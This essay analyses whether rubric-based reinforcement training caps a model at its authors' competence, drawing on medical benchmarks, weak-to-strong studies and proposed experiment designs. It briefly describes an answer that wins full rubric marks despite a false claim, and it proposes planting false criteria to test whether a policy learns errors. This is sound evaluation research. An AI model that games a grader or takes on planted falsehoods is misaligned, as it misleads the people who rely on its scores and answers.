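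Experts on a panel also often disagree with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) checked a sample of 3,000 graded examples from HealthBench, in which physicians had judged whether answers met given criteria. The physicians agreed with one another at a macro-F1 of 0.681, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them slightly better, at 0.707. Because the criteria were fixed, the physicians disagreed only about whether an answer met them. They would probably disagree more about which criteria to write, and a choosing test with a single author would reflect much of that author's personal taste.

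### How physicians score on physicians' rubrics

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, includes a baseline of answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and web access. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) reports that OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and chatbots. Physicians wrote the conversations and a rubric for each case, and Optometry Times reports that physicians also adjudicated as part of the process.

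The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a workspace with clinical search and other tools, and 48.1 without it. The physicians scored 43.7, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8. Cruz and Rey-Blanco give the same figures for GPT-5.4 and the physicians.

Physicians scored below 50 on physicians' rubrics, but they should have scored close to 100 if each rubric simply described the answer its author would have written. Some of the shortfall could come from one physician answering and others deciding what the answer should contain, and some from busy people writing short answers. Still, the score suggests that an adjudicated rubric requires much more than a physician writes unprompted, even with unlimited time. If this kind of rubric caps a policy, the cap is probably well above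 a typical physician's answer.

OpenAI also selected examples that were hard for models. About a third came from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in models, and the benchmark over-represents the most difficult conversations by a factor of 3.5. The models lead even though this selection probably lowered their scores more than the physicians'.

Models have improved further since then. *InclusionMed* (2026) ran 22 newer models on the same 525 tasks and reported scores by specialty. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 56.5 in paediatrics to 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology, all above the physicians' overall score of 43.7. However, its paediatrics score should be compared with paediatricians' scores on the paediatric cases, because a physician answering outside their specialty is easier to beat than the specialist who wrote the rubric.

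The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that, on the earlier HealthBench, physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, while physicians who wrote without a model's help scored lowest of all. By April 2025, editing no longer gave physicians this advantage, and unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored theirs.

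Even so, o3 scored only 0.60 on the benchmark as a whole, so its answers still lacked many points that the rubrics listed. The physicians as a group had thought of these points when writing the criteria, but an individual physician revising a model's answer didn't reliably add them. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions, so the task may suit models better than physicians.

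In OpenAI's 2026 comparison, one group of physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians across the criteria, which included accuracy, completeness and communication. Physicians can therefore prefer a model's answer to those their colleagues wrote, but it is harder to tell whether they prefer it for its medical content or its clarity. Judges with the same training as the writers may also miss the same mistakes, so a test of the cap needs reviewers who demonstrably know more than the rubric authors.

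### Why a higher score doesn't show greater knowledge

HealthBench Professional scores an answer much as rubric training does, so points for easy items can make up for missing an important one. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for the right drug and 4 each for warning signs, follow-up and a clear explanation. A physician who names the right drug in two lines and stops earns 8 of 20 points, or 0.40. A model that names the wrong drug but covers the other three items well outscores the physician with 12 points, or 0.60.

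A penalty for the wrong drug would narrow the gap, and many medical rubrics include penalties. But a model still gains points by writing everything a reader might want, while an expert tends to leave out what another expert already knows. *InclusionMed* reports HealthBench Professional scores with an adjustment for length, which corrects for the number of words but not for this difference in what models and experts choose to include.

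Details of the test can also change a score by as much as the 4.4 points by which GPT-5.4, without the clinical workspace, beat the physicians. MDIA, the medical system that Cruz and Rey-Blanco built, scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier version scored 61.0 when given only the user's last message and 66.0 when given the whole conversation. Cruz and Rey-Blanco put the statistical uncertainty of their score at about 2.3 points. If the other scores are about as uncertain, GPT-5.4's lead over the physicians could be due to chance.

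The authors' knowledge also limits what their rubrics can reveal. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that treating human opinion as the truth makes it hard to achieve, or even recognise, performance better than any human expert's. They describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from guidelines and other authoritative documents, recommended a higher dose of her diuretic. In the published case, her physician realised that another drug was causing the swelling, stopped that drug and reduced the diuretic. Rubric authors who followed the guidelines would probably reward the higher dose, so a policy that identified the real cause would lose points.

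Comparisons with a known outcome are better evidence of knowledge. *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* (Shah, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that used real emergency cases. With only the information available when patients arrived, o1 gave the right diagnosis or something close to it 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50 to 55% for physicians. A different task scored how well they explained their reasoning and proposed next steps, and o1 got full marks in 98% of cases, compared with 35% for the physicians. The tasks aren't directly comparable, but we would expect the much larger gap on written explanations if models are better at explaining themselves in writing than at medicine. The diagnostic comparison involved only two physicians, so it is a weak baseline for physicians in general.

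None of these studies isolates the effect of rubric training. To do that, a study would have to test one model before and after training on rubrics, with the people who wrote those rubrics as the baseline. HealthBench Professional used physicians' written answers as a baseline, but OpenAI didn't compare versions of GPT-5.4 with and without rubric training. The clinical workspace accounts for 10.9 of the 15.3 points by which ChatGPT for Clinicians beat the physicians. MDIA, which uses Gemini models without fine-tuning, scored about 19 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did in OpenAI's test, although Cruz and Rey-Blanco developed it by studying its failures on the same 525 tasks. So a system can score well above the physicians on their own rubrics without additional training.

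### Finding questions the authors can't answer

A useful question is one that the authors can't answer but somebody else can establish the right answer to. The policy also has to get it right sometimes before training, so that training can lower its score. Finally, the subject has to be close enough to the rubrics that training on them could affect the policy's answers. If the rubrics are about heart disease, an unchanged score on Roman law is no evidence about the cap.

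Questions like this take a lot of work to produce at the limits of human knowledge. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes that research mathematicians reportedly spent months producing a few hundred problems for the benchmark FrontierMath. It adds that generating problems automatically works only in fields with formal rules, and that making questions longer or more complex tends to make them ambiguous before it makes them harder. But a test of the cap needs only questions that are too hard for the people who wrote the rubrics, even if other experts or the best models can answer them.

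One source of questions beyond the authors' knowledge is results published after they finished their rubrics. The authors couldn't have put these results into the criteria, whatever their ability. For a pull-down test, the policy's pretraining data should be more recent than the rubrics, so that the data may include results the authors hadn't seen. If the data end before a result appeared, the policy has to work out the answer, which is much harder and often leaves it with no advantage over the authors that training could remove. Researchers also need to test the authors before they learn the results, because an author tested a year later may know them and appear more competent than they were when writing the rubrics.

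Medical guidelines are a good source of dated questions because each revision marks a change in accepted practice. ChronoEvo, the question set in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), follows guidelines through successive versions and covers 12 types of revision. To check its automatic grading, two physicians assessed 300 answers on three separate criteria: whether the answer recognised that the guideline had changed, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it took full account of the change. Separate judgments would help in a test of the cap, because a model might retain the fact that the advice has changed but lose the details.

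Correct answers to dated questions can later become wrong. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on an older question set, MedGUIDE. Its answers on liver cancer were still mostly correct, but the guidelines on the most common type of lung cancer had changed drastically. On the lung cancer questions, every model the researchers had updated with current knowledge scored below the original model. A researcher using that answer key would mistake a gain in knowledge for a loss. Someone therefore has to recheck the key on the day of grading.

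Neighbouring specialisms are an easier source of questions beyond the rubric authors' knowledge. If emergency physicians wrote the rubric on sodium bicarbonate, kidney specialists could write questions about the same patient that most emergency physicians would get wrong. The answers already exist, and other kidney specialists can check them. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that 94% of the points missed by an early version of their system required specialist knowledge, which suggests that specialists' rubrics contain a lot that a generalist would miss. But rubric authors can look up another field's textbook answers, so only questions they fail in an open-book test should count. The policy was probably trained on the same textbooks, which helps in a pull-down test unless it has memorised the exact questions from a public benchmark.

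Researchers can also use cases whose outcome is known but hidden until grading, such as a biopsy result or the result of an unpublished trial. Neither the authors nor the policy can look it up, and it doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. *InclusionMed* includes a private set of 312 cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its developers withheld the final diagnosis, the pathology findings and the experts' discussion from the models. But the original reports are public, so a model may have read the diagnosis during pretraining, and only unpublished outcomes rule that out.

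An outcome is also safer than an official document as an answer key. Kaul and Khurshid describe a woman whose repeated inflammation of the pancreas cleared up completely after treatment with ivacaftor, a drug approved for cystic fibrosis. They wrote a multiple-choice question about her and ran it through automatic checks of the kind that developers use to build benchmarks from drug labels. The checks accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer because the label doesn't cover this use. One recovery is weak evidence that a drug works, and Kaul and Khurshid consider "effective, with low certainty" the correct answer. But a key based on the label would penalise a policy for an answer that reflects the evidence.

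Open problems with checkable solutions are beyond every author, because nobody has solved them. A computer can check a formal proof, and a timed run can show whether an algorithm is faster. The answer can't be in the policy's training data unless somebody solved the problem without the researchers noticing. A correct solution from a rubric-trained policy would be strong evidence against the strict cap in that field. A failure would mean very little, since the authors fail too and the policy usually did before training. Medicine and law have few open questions that anyone can settle this way.

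| Source of questions | How certain it is that the authors can't answer | Main contamination risk | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results newer than the rubrics | High when they wrote the rubrics, lower later | Authors learn the result before their test, or the answer key goes out of date | Pull-down |
| Neighbouring specialisms | Moderate, and only after an open-book test | The policy has memorised public exam questions | Pull-down |
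| Sealed outcomes | Moderate, since a good author may work out the answer | Somebody has already published the case | Strict cap |
| Open problems | Very high | Somebody publishes a solution before grading | Strict cap |

If a policy has memorised a test question, it will look more capable than it is in a test of the strict cap. In a before-and-after comparison, memorisation raises both scores, so it can't create a false loss. But a memorised answer might survive training that weakens ordinary knowledge, which would hide a real loss.

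A workable procedure combines the sources:

1. Finish the rubrics, record the date and allow no further changes.
2. Have people other than the authors write the questions and answers, and lock the answers away.
3. Sample the untrained policy several times on each question, to see how often it is right.
4. Give the authors the open-book test, then the choosing test, without telling them how they did.
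5. Test the authors again on fresh versions of the questions they got wrong.

The last step looks like a formality, but without it an experiment can find a large lead that doesn't exist.

### The selection trap

Suppose the authors have a 60% chance of answering any of 200 questions correctly. None of the questions is beyond them, but sometimes they misread a detail or their search turns up the wrong page. On average they get 120 right and 80 wrong. A researcher keeps the 80 as "questions beyond the authors' knowledge" and gives them to a policy that is exactly as able as the authors. The policy gets 60% of them right, or 48. The authors score zero on the same questions because the researcher kept only those they had got wrong. The policy therefore seems to lead by 60 points, although it is no more able than the authors.

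A second, independent test of the authors on the same 80 topics corrects this problem. In this example they would get about 48 right, and the lead would disappear. The next table compares this case with one in which 40 of the 200 questions really are beyond the authors. In that case, the authors and the policy both have a 75% chance of getting each of the other 160 right, and the policy gets half of the difficult 40 right.

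| | No question is beyond the authors | 40 questions are beyond the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' score on all 200 questions | 60% | 60% |
| Questions they get wrong | 80 | 80 |
| Policy's score on those 80 | 60% | 62.5% |
| Authors' score on those 80 in the second test | 60% | 37.5% |
| Policy's real lead on those 80 | 0 points | 25 points |

After one test the two cases look almost the same. The second test separates them.

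Researchers should use the authors' score on the second test as the baseline, not use the test to throw out more questions. If they kept only the questions the authors got wrong twice, 32 would remain in the first case, and the authors' score on these would again be zero by construction. Researchers who want to filter twice need a third test to measure the baseline.

The tests also have to be independent. An author who sees the same question a week later may remember their answer and repeat a slip, which then looks like a gap in their knowledge. Asking about a new patient with the same underlying problem avoids this. If the claim is about the authors as a group, testing a second author of similar ability also works. Neither method works with authors who have already seen the correct answers.

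The same trap can produce a false pull-down. To find questions on which the policy leads, a researcher might keep those that the policy got right and the authors got wrong. If each has a 60% chance of getting any question right, about 48 of 200 questions will qualify even if neither knows more than the other. The policy's score on those 48 is 100%. If training then changes nothing, the policy will get about 29 of them (60%) right when it is tested again, and training on the rubrics will seem to have lowered its score by 40 points. To see that there was no loss, the researcher needs a fresh set of answers from the untrained policy, which would also score about 60%.

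## Experiments in which the rubric writers are models of known ability

Researchers can run this experiment more cheaply with language models instead of physicians as the rubric writers. A weaker model writes the rubrics, a stronger model trains on them, and both then take a test with known answers. If rubrics cap a model at their author's competence, the stronger model should no longer outscore the weaker one. Researchers can also measure a model's knowledge much more precisely than a physician's, because a model can answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of its last answer, while physicians get tired and remember the questions.

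The experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose an author model and a policy, and give both the same test, such as 1,000 medical exam questions. The author should score clearly lower.
2. Have the author write rubrics for several thousand other questions on the same subjects, without seeing the true answers or the policy's.
3. Train one copy of the policy on these rubrics until it gets nearly full marks.
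4. Train another copy on the true answers to the same questions.
5. Give the test to the author, the untrained policy and both trained copies.

Comparison with the untrained policy's score shows whether training helped or hurt. The copy trained on true answers shows how much the policy could have learned from the questions. If that copy doesn't improve either, a lack of improvement from training on the rubrics is no evidence of a cap.

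The grader needs a control too, because it can add knowledge the author lacks. If a weak author writes "names the correct first-line antibiotic" without knowing which antibiotic that is, a strong grader will fill in the answer, and the policy will train on the grader's knowledge instead of the author's. The author should therefore state the fact in the criterion. The grader can then be the author model or, for short facts, a program that looks for a match. Researchers can check a grader by giving it false criteria. A grader that adds no knowledge will pass an answer that repeats the false claim and fail one that corrects it.

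A run with random rewards is also useful, because Qwen models can seem to learn from rewards that carry no information. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) included one for this reason, and its rubric-trained policies did better than the policy trained on random rewards.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues tried the weak-teacher idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using labels instead of rubrics. They fine-tuned strong models on a weaker model's answers and measured how close the result came to training on the truth. Since then, other researchers have studied when a model can outdo the sources it imitates, and rubric studies have compared authors of very different ability, though rarely to look for a ceiling. Adapted to rubrics, the measure that Burns and colleagues used, the *performance gap recovered*, is

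$$\text{PGR}=\frac{S_{\text{rubric}}-S_{\text{author}}}{S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{author}}}$$

where $S_{\text{rubric}}$ is the score of the policy trained on the author's rubrics, $S_{\text{author}}$ is the author's own score and $S_{\text{true}}$ is the score of the policy trained on true answers. A value of 0 means the policy ended up level with the author, and 1 means the rubrics worked as well as the truth.

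Suppose the author scores 50, the policy trained on true answers scores 80 and the rubric-trained policy scores 68. The performance gap recovered is 18/30, or 0.6. The strict cap does not hold on this test, since 68 is well above 50.

But the formula leaves out the policy's score before training. If the untrained policy scored 55, training on the rubrics added 13 points. If it scored 70, training took away 2 points, yet the formula still gives 0.6. Replacing the author's score with the untrained policy's score gives (68 − 70)/(80 − 70), or −0.2, whose sign correctly shows the decline. A test for a ceiling needs both the author's score and the untrained policy's score.

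A small overall loss can also hide a large one. In this invented example, the researchers sort the 1,000 questions by whether the author usually gets them right:

| Questions | Number | Untrained policy correct | Rubric-trained policy correct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author usually right | 500 | 440 (88%) | 470 (94%) | +6 points |
| Author usually wrong | 500 | 260 (52%) | 210 (42%) | −10 points |
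| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 680 (68%) | −2 points |

The policy has moved towards the author in both rows. If it had got all 500 questions in the top row right, its total would have risen to 710, a one-point gain that would have hidden the loss of 50 correct answers in the other row. Sorting the questions is easy when the author is a model. Researchers can use one batch of the author's answers to sort the questions and a fresh batch to measure its baseline, which avoids the selection trap.

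If a policy's new mistakes on a four-option exam are random, it will pick the author's wrong option in about a third of them. If it picks that option on 45 of 60 questions that it answered correctly before training and now gets wrong, it has probably learned the author's errors. All models tend to pick some of the same wrong options, though, so the new mistakes of the copy trained on true answers are a better baseline than chance.

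### A ladder of rubric writers

Gunjal and colleagues came close to this design. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench questions, using rubrics written by models of different sizes, and then scored each trained model on 1,000 other HealthBench questions against physician-written criteria.

| Rubric author | Saw reference answers? | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 34.2% |
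| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | No | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | No | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | No | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | No | 31.1% |

When the models write rubrics without reference answers, the scores range from 31.1% to 34.2% and don't rise steadily with the size of the rubric writer. Rubrics from the 7-billion-parameter model led to a slightly higher score than those from the 32-billion-parameter model. The order of the bottom five probably means little, because similar runs can differ by as much. For example, in another comparison in the paper, a policy trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%.

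Showing o3-mini the reference answers improved the result from its rubrics by 3.5 points, more than the gap between the best and worst rubric writers without them. Physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, slightly less than o3-mini's with references. Access to the reference answers therefore seems to have mattered more than who wrote the rubrics.

These comparisons can't settle whether a rubric writer's ability caps the policy's, because no writer was weaker than the policy. The weakest writer, Qwen-7B-Instruct, is the instruction-tuned version of the policy's own base model, so even a strict cap would have left the policy room to improve. The evaluation also uses the physicians' criteria again, so the scores can't show knowledge the physicians lacked. A simple way to include a weaker writer would be to train the 72-billion-parameter model on the 7-billion-parameter model's rubrics and test both models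 on questions with known answers.

### A policy that outscored its author

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) compared a policy, Qwen3-4B, directly with the model that wrote its rubrics, Llama-4-Maverick. Llama-4-Maverick extracted a research goal, a list of criteria and a reference solution from each published paper. It wrote the solution with access to the paper and the criteria. Claude-4-Sonnet cut each list to the ten best criteria. Qwen3-4B was given only the goal and had to write a research plan for it.

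On the validation set, with Claude-4-Sonnet as the judge, the author's reference solutions met 24.1% of the criteria. The policy met 12.0% before training and 29.7% after, finishing 5.6 points above the author even though the author had read the paper that contained the answer.

The author's answer failed three quarters of the criteria, so the criteria didn't simply describe that answer. But the author's score is probably too low. Goel and colleagues found that Llama-4-Maverick left out many important details and produced a vague summary. Vagueness lowered the score because a criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also broke none of seven general guidelines, which required a specific and well-justified solution, among other things. A fairer baseline would let the author revise its solution until it met as many of its own criteria as it could.

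The comparison also covers only what the author asked for, so a policy can win by carrying out the author's requests more thoroughly than the author did, without knowing anything the author doesn't. The study's human experts compared plans from trained and untrained policies, but did not judge the author's solutions.

In another run, a policy trained on the seven guidelines alone, without the author's criteria for each goal, achieved half of the total improvement, reaching 20.9%. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy kept the score at 23.3%, just below the author's. The policy passed the author only when Goel and colleagues removed that penalty. Researchers who keep the penalty might therefore mistake its effect for a ceiling set by the rubrics.

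Fine-tuning the policy on the author's solutions worked far worse than training it with the author's criteria. The policy's score fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. It copied the solutions' style, down to the opening word, and began to miss requirements stated in the goal itself.

### Changing what the author knows

Researchers can also keep the same rubric-writing model and change what it can look up. Shao and colleagues did this while developing DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. The rubric-writing model wrote one set of rubrics from memory (closed-book) and another after reading web search results. A third run used one general instruction for every question. Each run lasted 500 steps and used only questions about scientific literature.

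| Rubrics used in training | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Closed-book rubrics slightly raised the policy's average across the four tests, but all of the gain came from ScholarQA, a test of literature synthesis that also scores citations. Most of that gain needed no knowledge of the individual question, since the general rubric produced it too. On the other three tests, closed-book rubrics lowered the policy's average from 48.5 to 46.3, while search-based rubrics lowered it only to 48.0.

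This result is consistent with a pull-down that a better-informed author mostly prevented, but it doesn't prove one. All four tests use rubrics for grading, so the policy may have lost points for how it wrote rather than what it knew. Specialising in scientific literature could also have hurt it elsewhere, although the search-based run used the same kind of questions and lost much less.

In the full method, the author reads the policy's answers and the pages the policy found at each training step, then writes new criteria for good points that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Without these additions, performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training went on. The author's competence isn't fixed, because it can learn from the policy's work. A test for a ceiling therefore has to leave out this step or retest the author after training.

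Shao and colleagues came close to testing a weak rubric writer when they replaced the GPT models with Qwen3-8B as both the grader and the writer of the evolving rubrics. With the same search tools, Qwen3-8B averaged 31.9 on the four tests. The policy started at 53.9 and reached 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 under the GPT models. (The four separate starting scores average 54.5, not 53.9, so the gain may be closer to 3.9 points than 4.4.) If the rubric writer's score were a ceiling, the policy should have lost more than 20 points.

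However, the policy was also Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on about 16,000 examples from GPT-5, and much of its lead over the rubric writer probably came from better searching and report writing. Qwen3-8B scored 5.9 on HealthBench with these search tools but 16.5 with a simpler retrieval method, which suggests that the lower score reflects poor tool use rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The rubric writer also read the policy's answers before writing criteria, and it may have been adding to initial rubrics from a stronger model. ScholarQA accounted for 13.0 of the 15.4 points gained across the four tests. The run is good evidence that a poor performer can write useful rubrics, but weaker evidence about cases where the writer lacks the relevant knowledge.

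In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy on rubrics from GPT-5, Gemini, existing benchmarks and the policy itself, using about 1,000 questions each time. Their rubric writer searches the web over several rounds and then turns its findings into criteria. They tested the trained policies on questions with known answers. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMLU are multiple-choice exams. The last column is the average of three tests of open-ended research and search.

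| Rubric author | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.8 | 73.8 | 81.8 | 48.4 |
| Existing benchmarks | 54.3 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 51.3 |
| Gemini | 57.3 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 51.1 |
| The policy, first round | 57.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| The policy, third round | 55.8 | 78.0 | 85.3 | 49.4 |

An 8-billion-parameter model's own rubrics raised its average exam score by 4 points in the first round, while GPT-5's rubrics raised it by less than 1. If the rubric writer's ability limited the model, GPT-5's rubrics should have done better on the exams, as they did on the research tasks.

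The exam scores are all consistent with samples of 400 questions, which would give each score a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, so the ranking is uncertain. The number and length of criteria can also confound any comparison between stronger and weaker authors. GPT-5 wrote about 24 very short criteria per rubric, while the small model wrote about 10 longer ones. When Mei and colleagues varied the size of the small model's rubrics, the most compact rubrics led to the best exam scores and the largest led to the best scores on the research tasks. The differences between authors may therefore come mostly from the length of their rubrics rather than their knowledge. An experiment that tests for a ceiling should keep the number and length of criteria the same for every author.

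A policy that writes its own rubrics starts out no more able than their author, so it can't show whether rubrics pull a stronger model down to the author's level. It did become better at exams than the earlier version of itself that wrote the rubrics. Mei and colleagues also retrained the original policy on the third-round rubrics alone and got nearly the same result, so the gain didn't come from extra training. But the policy had web access while it wrote the rubrics, and the exams may reward clearer reasoning as much as new facts. When they continued the process with a 30-billion-parameter model, its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth.

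### Planting false criteria

A weak author's mistakes are scattered, and researchers may not know where they all are. Researchers can control the mistakes by planting false criteria in the rubric. This also helps them distinguish mistakes the policy learns from the rubric and mistakes the rubric only fails to catch. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second kind, in which an answer names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia, and gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital. If a policy started to make such mistakes, a weak author would be partly responsible, but the policy wouldn't have learned them from the author.

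To plant errors, researchers could choose 200 facts that the policy nearly always gets right and write a plausible false version of each. The false version should swap in something of the same kind, such as one drug for another. They then pick 100 of the facts at random. The rubrics require the false version of those facts and the true version of the other 100. After training, the policy answers new questions that depend on the same facts in a different setting, and the researchers count how often it gives the exact falsehood they wrote.

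If it does so for 30% of the planted facts and 3% of the others, the adoption rate is the difference, 27 points. Testing on new questions matters because a policy might repeat a false dose when given the training question again but still calculate correctly for another patient. Answers that give both versions need their own category, since a policy can satisfy a false criterion by mentioning the claim without endorsing it.

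A low adoption rate might only mean that the policy never produced the false claim, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. If the claim appears in 1% of the policy's answers, a group of sixteen has a 15% chance of containing it at least once. At 0.1%, the chance is under 2%. When only one answer contains the claim and all sixteen score the same on the rest of the rubric, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87, which reinforces the claim very strongly.

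A policy that almost always gets a fact right before training may be largely unaffected by a rubric writer's mistake about it, while a policy that sometimes gets it wrong could learn the mistake quickly. Researchers should measure how often the policy produces each falsehood before training and include some that it produces occasionally. They should also vary how many rubrics repeat the same error.

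### Models that outdo the sources they imitate

Research on imitation has shown that a model can beat its teachers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in online chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The models received only the text of the games, with no rules and no reward for winning. Against the chess program Stockfish, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500.

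They did so only at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest spread their choices evenly over ten worse ones. A model that copies them faithfully also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a low temperature it almost always plays that move, because each of the others has only a 6% chance, so in effect it takes a majority vote of the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that reproduces the players' mixture of moves can't beat the best player.

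The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players vary less in their moves, so there are fewer independent errors to cancel. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the sources it learns from. In *skill denoising*, the sources make different mistakes, which cancel out. In *skill selection*, each source writes mostly about what it knows, so the model learns each subject from a source that knows it. In *skill generalisation*, the model combines facts from different sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

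They tested all three with simulated experts, using a network of facts about invented people and places. Each expert gets some of the facts right and holds false versions of the others. The models learned from short texts that the experts generated. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When experts kept to their own subjects, models came close to perfect even though each expert knew at most 10% of the facts. Questions that linked two experts' facts were harder, and a model got 34% of them right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It got more than 60% right when it could write out the intermediate step.

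Researchers could adapt this testbed to rubrics by first teaching a policy most of the true facts, then having simulated authors write criteria from their own partly false versions. A typical criterion would require an answer to name a certain town as someone's birthplace. A program could grade the answers by matching names, so the grader would add no knowledge. Because the facts are invented, the policy could not have learned them before the experiment. For every fact, the researchers would know whether the policy had learned it before training on the rubrics, which version each simulated author had, and how many authors shared an error.

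Denoising should carry over to rubrics, without needing a low temperature. Suppose many questions ask about the same fact and a different author writes each rubric. The average reward for a claim is then the share of authors who require it. If 20% require the truth and the other 80% are spread evenly over forty falsehoods, the truth earns a point 20% of the time and each falsehood 2%. A policy that maximises reward will learn the truth, whereas an imitator at ordinary temperature would state it only 20% of the time. But if 30% of the authors share one false belief, that belief earns the most reward. Shared mistakes are therefore more dangerous than frequent but scattered ones. Training on a single author's rubrics is also risky, because the author will write any false belief into every rubric that touches on it, and there are no other authors' rubrics to outweigh it.

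Selection should carry over too, provided that authors write rubrics mainly in their own field. The way an imitator learns facts does not carry over. Models trained on the simulated experts' texts could memorise the facts in them, whereas a policy in rubric training has to guess. If a fact has 200 possible answers and the policy guesses at random, a group of sixteen answers includes the right one less than 8% of the time. Starting with a policy that lacks the facts would therefore make rubrics seem more limiting than they are for a model that already knows a great deal.

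The imitation results help least with combining facts, because no author can write a criterion for an answer that none of them knows. The testbed could still measure how rubric training affects this ability. A policy that already answers linked questions would train on rubrics about single facts, each from an author who knows only one half of a link. If its accuracy stays the same on single facts but falls on linked questions, the training has weakened an ability that no author had, without making the policy forget the facts it needs.

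## Blinded review by experts stronger than the authors

Developers use rubrics partly for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a treatment plan or a research proposal. For these tasks, someone has to judge whether the trained policy's work is better than what the rubric's authors would write. The authors can't do this themselves, because they would mark down work that corrects one of their own mistakes.

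The reviewer has to be a *stronger expert*, someone who has shown on separate questions with known answers that they know more than the authors. The review should also be *blinded*, meaning reviewers don't know who or what wrote each answer. Researchers first recruit and test the reviewers, then collect the answers, hide their sources, match their length and formatting, and shuffle them. The reviewers give all their judgments before seeing a rubric.

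### Proving that the reviewers are stronger

Reputation is a poor way to choose reviewers. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts agreed on who would do best, but their rankings predicted the actual scores poorly.

A general quiz may not help much either. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether research claims would replicate. Their overall quiz scores didn't convincingly predict their accuracy, and the researchers found no link between accuracy and education, publications or experience. Questions on statistical concepts, which the task required, seemed to predict accuracy better than questions about the research field.

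The safest qualifying test is therefore the reviewing task itself. Candidates choose the better of two answers to questions whose outcomes the researchers already know, and in some pairs the better answer should be the less polished one. The rubric authors take the same test. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* explains that without a weaker group for comparison, nobody can tell whether a high score reflects expertise or an easy test. It also recommends piloting the questions, since a test that everyone passes or everyone fails can't separate the groups.

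If the authors choose correctly 60% of the time and the reviewers 80%, a little over 80 independent answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it would show that the reviewers are stronger as a group, although some individuals may not be. Researchers who drop the low scorers should test the rest again, because some of them may have scored well by luck.

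Weak reviewers also make a real difference harder to detect. If the policy's answer is better on 70% of the questions, reviewers who choose correctly 80% of the time will prefer it in 62% of cases (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The authors, who choose correctly 60% of the time, would prefer it in only 54%. Detecting a 62% preference takes about 134 independent judgments, while detecting a 54% preference takes more than 1,200.

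That calculation assumes reviewers' mistakes are random. If reviewers learned the same outdated dosing rule as the authors, they will prefer the wrong answer every time the rule comes up, and extra judgments won't correct the error. Kidney specialists who pass the test are therefore better reviewers of emergency physicians' rubrics than other emergency physicians are.

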